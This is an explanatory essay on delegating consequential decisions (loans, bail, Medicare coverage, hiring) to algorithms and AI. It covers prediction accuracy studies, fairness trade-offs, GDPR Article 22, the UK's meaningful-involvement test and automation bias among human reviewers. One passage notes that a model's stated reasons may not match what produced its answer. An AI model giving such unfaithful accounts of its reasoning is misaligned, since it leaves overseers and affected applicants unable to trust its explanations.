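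Caputo is writing about AI systems that help to govern AI, and suggests that people might keep some matters for themselves, such as the level at which a risk counts as critical. The principles carry over to humbler delegations. Tomašev and colleagues add more technical requirements. Whoever delegates should specify the system's role, its resources, how much freedom it has to set its own sub-goals, and how often it reports. For high-stakes work, its permissions should cover only the task in hand and lapse when the task ends. If it passes part of the work to another system, it should pass on only the permissions which that part needs. The bank's small loans might work like this:

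| To settle beforehand | What the bank might choose |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Lend to businesses likely to repay, counting £500 of harm for each good borrower refused |
| Limits | £5,000 per loan and £200,000 a week in total |
| Matters kept for people | The cut-off, the definition of default, and appeals |
| Reasons and records | A stored file for each case, with the facts that changed the outcome |
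| Checking | An officer re-examines 50 refusals a week, chosen at random |
| Permissions | Access to an applicant's accounts until the decision, then none |
| Withdrawal | Applications return to officers if refusals rise by a quarter in a week |

Good terms also allow the system to object. In organisations, people carry out a certain range of instructions without thinking about them, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that AI systems comply with any instruction that doesn't break a fixed rule. If a firm borrows £4,900 on Monday and a second firm at the same address asks for £4,900 on Tuesday, both loans are within the limit, but a system worth delegating to would stop and ask somebody.

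The duty to give true reasons is the hardest to transfer, since a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Caputo hopes that research into how AI models work will eventually reveal more about their reasons than anyone can learn about an official's. Until then, a bank can test a stated reason by changing the fact it mentions and running the application again. All this costs money, and for small, routine tasks, writing and enforcing the terms may cost more than the delegation saves.

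### The argument from better performance

People delegate many decisions to machines because machines are faster and cheaper. The argument that people *ought* to delegate some decisions is that machines make them more accurately and consistently than people do, and decisions should go to whoever makes them best. This argument has moral force, because someone wrongly jailed would take little comfort in knowing that a human made the mistake.

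Evidence for the first premise is nearly a century old. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) begins with the sociologist Burgess, who in 1928 published a study of 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons. Burgess predicted how they would do on parole by counting how many of 21 facts about each prisoner were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists who also made predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

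In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students from test scores, school records, personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation that used only an aptitude test and school grades did about as well for women and better for men. A 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock correctly identified 90% of those who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff identified 52%. Many of the scale's inputs were impressions of the kind that the staff routinely formed, which suggests that the staff noticed useful things about their patients but combined them badly.

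When the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed comparisons of expert and statistical prediction in 1954, there were about 20, and the statistical method had done at least as well in essentially all of them. By 1996 Grove and Meehl could count 136, covering diagnosis, job performance, bankruptcy, violence and many other subjects. The formula was clearly better in 64, the experts were clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were close to a tie. A clear difference was one like that between 50% and 60% correct. The experts often had more information than the formula and never had less, and their training and experience made little difference to the results. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), the full analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average.

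Grove and Meehl thought it fair to count the 64 tied studies in favour of the formula, because formulas cost less. Lower cost may be a good reason to use a formula, but the ties are not evidence that formulas are more accurate. The studies also compared predictions rather than decisions.

### Outcomes nobody sees

Bail decisions depend more directly on prediction than sentencing decisions do. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied judges who had to choose between jailing defendants before trial and releasing them. The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be rearrested. In sentencing, a judge may jail a low-risk defendant because the crime deserves it, so a researcher would be wrong to count that decision as a failed prediction.

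But bail decisions are also hard to evaluate because we can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose judges see 100 defendants with identical records. They release 60, of whom 12 fail to return to court, and jail the other 40. To judge whether a machine should have released all 100, we need to know how many of those 40 would have failed to return. If they were like the others, eight would have. If the judges jailed them for something the record leaves out, such as a threat to leave town, it might have been 30. If all 100 had been released, the total failing to return could have been anywhere from 12 to 52.

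D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for testing a new system come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac dealt with it by assuming that prisoners were like free people with the same score.

Kleinberg and colleagues could use a better method because cases went to judges at random and some judges were much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and 18 fail to return, while a strict judge releases 70 out of 100 and 12 fail to return. Random assignment makes the two groups of defendants alike on average, so the researchers can start with the 90 people the lenient judge released and have the algorithm choose the 20 it rates riskiest to jail. If nine of those 20 were among the 18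 who failed to return, the algorithm would have released 70 people, as the strict judge did, but with nine failures instead of 12. This comparison uses only observed outcomes. There are none for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the researchers repeated their simulation under a range of assumptions about them.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the simulated algorithm could cut crime, measured mainly as failure to appear, by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. They were too lenient with high-risk people facing a minor charge and too harsh with low-risk people facing a serious one. Strict judges jailed extra people from across the whole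 range of risk rather than concentrating on the riskiest defendants.

A model trained only to imitate the judges also did better than the judges. Such a model keeps a judge's general policy but drops the day-to-day variation, so this result supports the claims about both consistency and accuracy. In a 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues attributed the judges' problem to treating noise as signal.

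More recent findings are mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) of pretrial decisions between release on a signature and release on cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor points score, made more mistakes than judges deciding alone and would have required cash from more people who did not go on to offend. Kleinberg and colleagues tested a much more powerful method, in which hundreds of small decision trees correct each other's errors. Courts rarely use such methods. The review found only one example of advanced machine learning in criminal risk assessment, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

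So in the same field, one machine outperforms judges in simulation, while another, which courts actually use, does worse than they do. The first premise is true of particular systems doing particular jobs, and a court cannot use one system's record to justify buying another. The failure of a points score is also very little evidence about current AI. The trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored physicians who had access to it is better evidence for newer systems, although it tested diagnostic reasoning rather than the treatment of real patients.

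### Best by what standard?

The second premise assumes that people agree on what makes a decision good. The philosopher James Moor raised this issue in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He was open to letting computers decide wherever they proved more competent than people, except on basic goals and values. Nobody can rate a decision-maker's competence without a goal to measure it against.

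Strict and lenient judges may agree about a defendant's risk and still disagree about whether it is worse to jail someone harmless or release someone dangerous. Fairness also requires a value judgement, which better engineering cannot remove. Suppose 50 out of 100 people in one group would reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in another. In both groups, a tool flags 80% of those who would reoffend and 20% of those who would not. In the first group it flags 50 people, of whom 40 would reoffend, so 80% of its flags are right. In the second it flags 32 people, of whom 16 would reoffend, so only half of its flags are right. The tool meets one standard of fairness, equal error rates, but fails another, equally reliable flags. Unless its predictions are perfect, no tool can meet both standards while the groups reoffend at different rates.

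Designers' aims can conflict with accuracy too. In February 2024 Google's Gemini image generator, which had hidden instructions to show a diverse range of people, produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) uses this case to show how many choices about values designers make behind output that looks neutral.

The usual reply is that people can set the aims and delegate the rest, which works where the law has narrowed the aims, as it had for bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a study by Rambachan (2024), using the same bail data, which estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting a model decide only where such mistakes occurred was better than leaving every case to the judges, but letting it decide every case was better only under some policy preferences. A court could therefore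 justify the limited use of the model to people who disagree about how strict bail should be, but it would have to settle that disagreement before letting the model decide every case.

### A person's own case

Reuben Binns, who studies computing and law, defends an ideal of individual justice, which requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits instead of generalising from other cases. Susienka similarly objects that a machine would judge her by her postcode and her parents' actions, when she deserves a judgement about her own case. She goes too far in claiming that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, since a patient whose scan shows a 50% chance of illness has learned something important about themselves. But the estimate may leave out what makes this patient unusual.

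Human judges also generalise, often from less information, so a defendant who appears before one may not get much individual attention. In an experiment described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a rule with only two factors best described how 75.5% of participating judges decided on bail. A later study found the same pattern in the records of two British courts. In an older American study, judges who said they weighed the charges, criminal history, employment and local ties in fact relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

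A human judge can take in a fact that nobody expected, as the loan officer did with the roadworks. A language model could read a letter about the roadworks, so this advantage is smaller than it was when most of these studies took place. A bank can test whether the model gives the roadworks the right weight. If it doesn't, the bank can let the system decide ordinary applications and send a person any case in which the applicant raises something new.

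### The right to a human decision

Susienka argues that when the stakes are high, something would be missing from a machine's decision even if the machine were accurate, everyone agreed on its aims, and it had taken account of each defendant's unusual facts. People owe each other what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect due to someone simply as a human moral agent. When a court sends a person to prison for life, she thinks this respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight", which means endorsing this sentence for this person, aware of what it will do to their life. A clerk who reads out a machine's sentence has not done so, even if every expert would agree with the sentence.

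Her argument is mainly about judges, doctors and others who already have duties to the people they decide about, and it extends to the decision-makers' own dignity. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence may start to wonder whether the law is right. If a machine imposes it, nobody has that experience, and citizens may lose the sense that they are responsible for how their society treats people. She rejects the reply that a machine would treat people as equals by handling them identically, because identical treatment is not the same as recognition. She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should work out which ones.

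The legal scholar Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) is mostly a critique of such a right, though Susienka counts him among its supporters. Huq doubts that the usual complaints about machines justify a right to a human decision, since human decisions are often opaque and biased too. He proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

The right could also harm the people it protects. If judges wrongly jailed 12 defendants in every 100 and a machine wrongly jailed eight, guaranteeing a human decision would mean wrongly jailing four more in every 100. Some defendants might accept a higher risk in return for being judged by a person, but it is hard to see why the others should have to. Letting each defendant choose would answer the part of Susienka's argument about defendants, but not the part about judges and citizens.

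A human decision does not guarantee recognition either. A judge who spends two minutes on a case bears little of the burden of deciding it. Susienka describes something closer to a right to someone's full attention, which a judge could still give after reading a machine's recommendation, as long as the judge had the time and power to reject it. Her argument therefore counts against replacing human decision-makers in courts and hospitals, but not against using machines to support them. It is weaker for a £5,000 loan, where the lender and applicant may have had no relationship to begin with.

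### One error, repeated

Tomašev and colleagues warn that when many people delegate to the same few systems, failures become correlated and can spread. This can be a problem even if the shared system is better than what it replaces. Suppose the baker would be a good borrower and can apply to five banks. If each bank's officers wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse the baker is 1 in 100,000. Now suppose all five banks buy the same model, which wrongly refuses only 5%. Each bank wrongly refuses half as many good borrowers as before, but one good borrower in 20 cannot get a loan from any of them.

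The example exaggerates the difference, because human errors are not independent. Officers at different banks took the same courses and may share the same prejudices, and the bail judges tended to make the same mistake of giving too much weight to the current charge. An error in a shared algorithm is also easier to fix. Caputo notes that algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than people, and one update can reach all five banks overnight. But somebody has to find the error first, which is harder when every bank gives the same answer, because no bank has a record of successful loans to people the others refused.

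Banks could keep some variety by using systems from different makers, or by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model would refuse. Random lending deliberately makes some decisions worse to learn which refusals were mistakes. A bank could not do this if it always gave each decision to whoever would make it best, which is a reason to apply the second premise to whole arrangements rather than to single decisions.

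### What people choose when they can delegate

In surveys, people tend to object to machines making moral decisions, even when the results are good. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, tested what people do when the decision is their own, in two experiments with 5,639 participants in total. Each participant could leave in place a $5 donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child, or switch to a $7 donation that would give vitamin A to seven children. The researchers paid out one donation in ten. Before choosing, some participants could hand the decision to an AI and others could hand it to another participant, whose own choice the researchers would copy. Those who handed it over would never learn the result.

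In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% of those offered an AI delegated to it, compared with 6.75% of those offered a human. The results did not differ significantly between choices about which donation to make and choices about which to destroy. In the second, with more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. The experiments show that people are more willing to delegate moral choices to an AI than to a stranger, but not that they are eager to give up those choices, since most people kept the decision in every version.

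When asked why, 44% of the students who delegated to the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, while fewer than 4% of those who delegated to a person gave that reason. Students who delegated to a person more often wrote that they wanted to hand over responsibility (44%) than those who delegated to the AI (19%).

Hüholt and Szech suspect that people's belief that delegating leads to a better decision is partly an excuse. In the second experiment, the choice was real for some participants and hypothetical for others. Making it real raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7% and lowered delegation to a human from 20.7% to 15.9%. It also raised opinions of AI, but only among people who could delegate to one. They rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the choice was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical, while people offered a human delegate rated it at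 2.47 either way. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so earlier attitudes to AI do not explain the pattern.

The shift is small and may have a more innocent explanation than self-deception. People who face a real choice and can use an AI have a reason to think harder about what it can do, which the other groups lack. Self-deception fits the results on responsibility better than it fits this shift, since people who delegated felt less responsible than people who decided, and the gap was larger with an AI. But people who already felt less responsible may have been more likely to delegate.

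The participants came closer to abdicating their decision than to delegating it, because they set no limits, received no report and could not change their minds. They also knew nothing about the AI, a neural network that Hüholt and Szech had trained on the choices of participants who decided for themselves. Those who expected it to decide better than a person were therefore relying on an imitation of other participants' choices.

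## When a person signs but the machine has decided

Unlike the participants who knowingly delegated their donation decisions, an officer who signs a refusal proposed by software may believe that the decision was their own. Organisations often keep an officer in the process because the law is stricter about decisions made without one, so it can matter a lot whether the signature reflects the officer's own judgement.

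By the test used for the baker's loan, the software supports the officer's judgement only if the officer could decide differently for a good reason, and would. Formal authority only establishes that the officer could. Two officers might each approve 98 refusals out of 100. One reads every file and finds two mistakes. The other signs everything except the refusals of two applicants whose names she recognises. Their records look the same because they don't show what each officer would have done if the software had been wrong about another file.

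### A score that settles the loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

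Her case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation that makes such a decision must also give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA would have to give OQ this information only if its score was itself a decision.

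In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself a decision when the score plays a determining role in whether someone gets a loan. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness. Software alone produced the score, so the processing was solely automated. The effect on OQ, the loan applicant, was significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the scores. The German court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

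The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would owe OQ an explanation it could not give, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but would not have to explain it to her.

This reasoning makes it largely unnecessary to ask whether a bank employee looked at OQ's file. The CJEU treated SCHUFA's scoring as a decision in itself, and no human was involved in it, so a signature at the bank matters only as evidence of how heavily the bank relies on scores. This approach deals neatly with rubber-stamping, but it was designed for a case with three parties. If a bank scores applicants with its own model, the obvious dispute is again about what its staff contributed.

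Nathan Genicot's commentary *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) welcomes the ruling but points out that, oddly, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how the recipient uses it. OQ's score of 85.96% would be a decision if it went to a bank that refuses everyone below 90%, but not if it went to a bank that treats it as one factor among several. The agency has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the score. Landlords, employers and insurers use these scores too. Genicot suggests that one solution would be to treat every credit score as a decision. An American law already requires credit agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, whatever the scores are used for.

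The ruling also leaves unclear how strongly a lender must draw on the score. It refers to refusals in "almost all cases" but doesn't specify what would follow if banks refused 70% of low scorers. A high refusal rate doesn't prove reliance either, since careful officers may simply agree with an accurate score.

OQ's other obstacle, trade secrecy, is now easier to overcome. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a February 2025 ruling in which the CJEU required companies to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims trade secrecy must put that claim to a regulator or court rather than simply refuse to answer.

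### Article 22 now

The text of Article 22 has not changed since the SCHUFA ruling, but the European Commission has proposed rewriting it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the Council of the EU, where member states negotiate such changes, seemed to have dropped the changes to Article 22. By May, most of the rewrite was back. However, Barczentewicz, who supports the Commission's reform, reports in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the Council had restored the phrase "right not to be subject". The CJEU reads that phrase as a general ban, which protects people whether or not they complain.

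The Commission also wanted to make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would widen the exception considerably, since a human could have decided nearly any loan application. The May draft kept this only in a recital, an explanatory passage that does not bind courts the way an article does.

The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot begin until Parliament also has a position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. For now, the old article applies in full.

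Regulators are also enforcing it. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case because it began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the system suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed some with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes this and plans to appeal. It says that its policies include human reviews and that it never automated permanent removals, according to CNA's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

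If the Dutch findings are right, nobody signed anything in this case, which makes it easier than cases in which somebody did. Rijo notes that guidance from EU regulators in 2017 required human involvement to be more than "a token review". Regulators still have to work out which reviews are token.

### The British test

The UK put the idea into law in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. The rule has been in force since 5 February 2026. A minister can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case.

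The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services than for everyone else, who must show that the human involvement in a decision was meaningful. An intelligence service's decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If an officer signed 300 refusals without reading any, the refusals would probably not count as entirely automated, as long as the officer could have rejected them.

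The draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives five criteria. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

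The requirements for meaningful human involvement apply to every decision about a person. If a manager checks one refusal in 20, the other 19 have had no human involvement. The review must also come before the decision takes effect, so a bank cannot rely on having a person look at a refusal only after the applicant complains. In one example that the regulator counts as meaningful involvement, an automatic clocking-in system flags an employee who keeps arriving late, and an HR manager reviews the records and decides to issue a warning.

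The five criteria describe the conditions in which a person could catch an error, which is usually as much as a regulator can see from outside. But they leave out how much time a reviewer has and what happens to reviewers who disagree with the system too often. The list is not meant to be complete, and a regulator could treat either factor as evidence that a reviewer lacked real discretion. It would be better to state this explicitly, since both can undermine a review that meets all five criteria on paper.

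Failing the test has different consequences in the UK and the EU. The EU bans solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies. The UK now generally allows them, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes them in the UK must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. A UK firm therefore has less reason to hire a token reviewer, because it can often automate openly, but it can still avoid those safeguards by claiming that its staff decide.

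Many employers seem to be wrong, perhaps without realising it, when they say their hiring software only supports human decisions. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the regulator spoke to more than 30 employers about software that screens job applicants. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that many described their tools as supporting decisions, when the evidence suggested that the tools were often making them without meaningful human involvement. The regulator itself, as quoted by Chambers, said that many were "likely" relying on solely automated decisions. The employers volunteered, so the finding does not show how common the problem is across the country.

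The recruitment findings cast doubt on surveys that ask firms about their own systems. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment from the same month, cites a government survey in which only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making. It notes that many firms label their systems "decision support" and infers that true automation is rare because these systems keep some human involvement. The recruitment findings suggest that the label proves very little. In another survey cited there, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% said they did so significantly, but neither figure measures how many errors they found.

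### An estimate and a target

An American dispute shows how people can be formally free to disagree with a system and still have strong reasons not to. Many older Americans get their public health insurance, Medicare, through private insurers. These insurers pay for rehabilitation in a nursing home after an injury, but only for as long as the patient needs it. A company called naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, helped insurers judge when that need had ended. Its program, nH Predict, compared each patient with millions of earlier ones and estimated how many days the patient would stay.

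The estimate did not cut off anyone's care by itself. On paper, two people reviewed each case: a care coordinator, who followed the patient's progress and could recommend ending payment, and a medical director, a physician, who made any formal denial.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the system for the health news site STAT. In *Denied by AI* (2023), they described Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The program estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer stopped paying. According to her medical notes, she was in severe pain and could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of further treatment.

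That November, Ross and Herman reported that managers had told coordinators to keep patients' stays within 3% of the time the program predicted. The company later tightened this target to 1%. Former employees said they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed it.

A 1% margin leaves hardly any room for judgement. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients with predicted stays of 15 days each, or 300 days in total. If the target applies to the total, the patients can share three extra days. One patient with an infection who needs another week would put the coordinator over the limit, unless others went home early.

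In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and his family paid for his care for about a year, until he died. The families allege that the program's estimates replaced doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth denies this and has said that the program does not make coverage decisions but serves as a guide to the care a patient may need.

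In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could decide whether the company had kept that promise without judging whether each patient needed more care. The case could then move to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

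If the families are right, the physician did sign, but too late to affect the decision, because the coordinator had already shaped the case around the estimate. Evidence about the targets is therefore more useful than evidence about who signed. It helps show what staff would have done with a patient who clearly needed longer, which is the "would" half of the test for support.

### Why reviewers defer

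Reviewers also defer to the machine when nobody threatens them. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against other available evidence, can lead a person to do something wrong because the machine recommended it, or to miss something because the machine gave no warning. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested for missed events with students in a flight simulator. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a monitoring aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one.

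Expertise only partly protects people from following a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right on about 80% of scans when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy was 82% with correct suggestions and 46% with wrong ones. These radiologists had the scan in front of them and were trained to read it, and they would have met most of the British regulator's criteria.

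More recent experiments with chatbots found a similar pattern. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) calls it "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny, in place of both their intuition and their own reasoning. In three experiments, 1,372 participants solved puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Some could choose to consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set up to give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others, at random.

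In the first experiment, participants consulted the assistant on more than half of the puzzles. Their accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than that of people without an assistant when the assistant was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Having the assistant also made people more confident, even though half of its answers were wrong. The pattern persisted under time pressure. It also persisted when people were paid for correct answers and told immediately how they had done, although payment and feedback led them to reject more of the wrong answers.

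These were puzzles designed to mislead, and participants had little at stake, so the figures may not carry over to a hospital or a bank. But they help explain why deference persists. If an assistant adds 25 points when it is right and subtracts 15 when it is wrong, people gain on average as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time. Deferring to a good system is therefore often sensible for someone who wants to be right as often as possible. But an organisation hires a reviewer to catch the system's mistakes, and deferring lets those mistakes through.

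A human signature is a weaker check when the signer has little time. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Even a well-trained, conscientious doctor cannot read a medical file in that time. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and described the system as a way to pay routine claims faster.

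Disagreeing also usually takes more work than agreeing. An officer who accepts a recommendation clicks once, while one who rejects it may have to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval. Mistakes are also more visible when the officer disagrees. If the officer approves a loan against the software's advice, people will notice a default, but if the officer follows advice to reject an applicant, nobody will find out whether that person would have repaid. An officer who thinks the software is slightly more likely to be wrong than right may still have good personal reasons to follow it.

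### Does requiring a reviewer make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that it can. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight. He makes two claims. The first is that people cannot do what these policies ask of them, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. The second is that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed systems. An agency that might otherwise have to defend an inaccurate or unfair tool can point to the human who has the last word, and the public stops worrying about the tool. (The reviewer may also end up taking the blame.)

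An agency would be entitled to cite its human reviewers in defence of a tool if they caught most of its errors. If they catch few, their main effect may be to protect the tool from criticism. In an extreme case, a legislature might refuse to buy a benefits system that wrongly rejects one claim in ten, then accept the same system with a reviewer who corrects one in 20 of those mistakes. Out of 1,000 claims, the reviewer would cut wrong rejections from 100 to 95, but without the reviewer the legislature would not have bought the system that made them. Whether claimants would be better off without the system depends on how many mistakes the previous method made.

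Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

People can sometimes catch a machine's errors at work. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives staff on its child welfare hotline a risk score to help them decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with those they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against information from the call and from county records. But the radiologists had independent evidence too, so having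 it does not guarantee that people will catch errors.

The design of the review also matters. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to make decisions about food with help from a simulated AI. Some saw its recommendation with an explanation. Others had to do something first, such as making their own choice, waiting, or asking to see the recommendation. People who had to take these steps followed wrong recommendations less often than those who only got explanations. But they least liked the designs that helped most, so a bank that chose its software by asking its officers which they preferred would probably choose a less effective one. The benefit also went mainly to people who already enjoyed effortful thinking.

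This evidence refutes the strongest version of Green's first claim, that people cannot oversee algorithms at all. It does not refute his proposal and arguably supports it, because review worked in some settings and failed in others that seemed similar. An agency therefore needs evidence from its own reviewers. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. Barczentewicz notes that lawmakers have postponed the duties for many of these systems until 2 December 2027, which leaves time to test whether the oversight works.

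### What override rates leave out

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, is the easiest figure for organisations to produce. An override can correct a mistake or create one, so the rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers improve decisions, even if a rate close to zero looks like rubber-stamping and a higher one looks like independence.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 60 of the wrong ones but reverses 45 of the 900 right ones. She has overridden 105 recommendations and left 85 errors, 40 that she missed and 45 that she added. The table compares her with other reviewers, including one who picks 105 recommendations at random and reverses them.

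| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The reviewer above | 105 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| Reverses 105 at random | 105 | 10.5 | 94.5 | 184 |
| Finds every mistake | 105 | 100 | 5 | 5 |

The last three reviewers all have an override rate of 10.5%, but they leave between 5 and 184 errors. The random reviewer looks as independent as the other two but does much more harm than someone who approves everything.

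A low override rate is also ambiguous. If another system makes five mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and its reviewer overrides only those five, the rate is 0.5% and the reviewer has made no errors. A higher target for overrides would push that reviewer to reject correct recommendations to look diligent.

An error count also doesn't measure how serious each error is. If the 60 corrected mistakes had each given a patient a few unnecessary days in a nursing home, and the 45 new ones each wrongly denied a patient care, the reviewer might have made things worse overall despite reducing the number of errors.

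Appeals have a similar problem. The *Lokken* complaint alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The reversals show that something went wrong in those 18 cases, but not how many of the 9,980 denials that were not appealed were also wrong. Patients with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, and many with equally strong cases may have been too ill to do so.

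### Finding out whether a reviewer is reviewing

Measuring what a reviewer adds requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. One way to know is to plant errors. Airports do this with X-ray machines that occasionally insert the image of a weapon into a picture of a real bag, then display a message telling the screener it was a test. A bank could take old applications from people who are known to have repaid, attach a false recommendation to refuse, and mix them into the officer's queue. This also avoids the problem that nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

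If an officer catches 30 out of 50 planted errors, the best estimate is that she catches 60% of errors like these, give or take about 14 percentage points. The bank also needs to include files with correct recommendations to find out how many she wrongly overturns. Otherwise an officer who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score. The bank should ensure that no planted refusal reaches a real applicant. The planted errors should also resemble the system's real ones, because an officer who notices a recorded age of 212 may still miss an ordinary mistake in the accounts.

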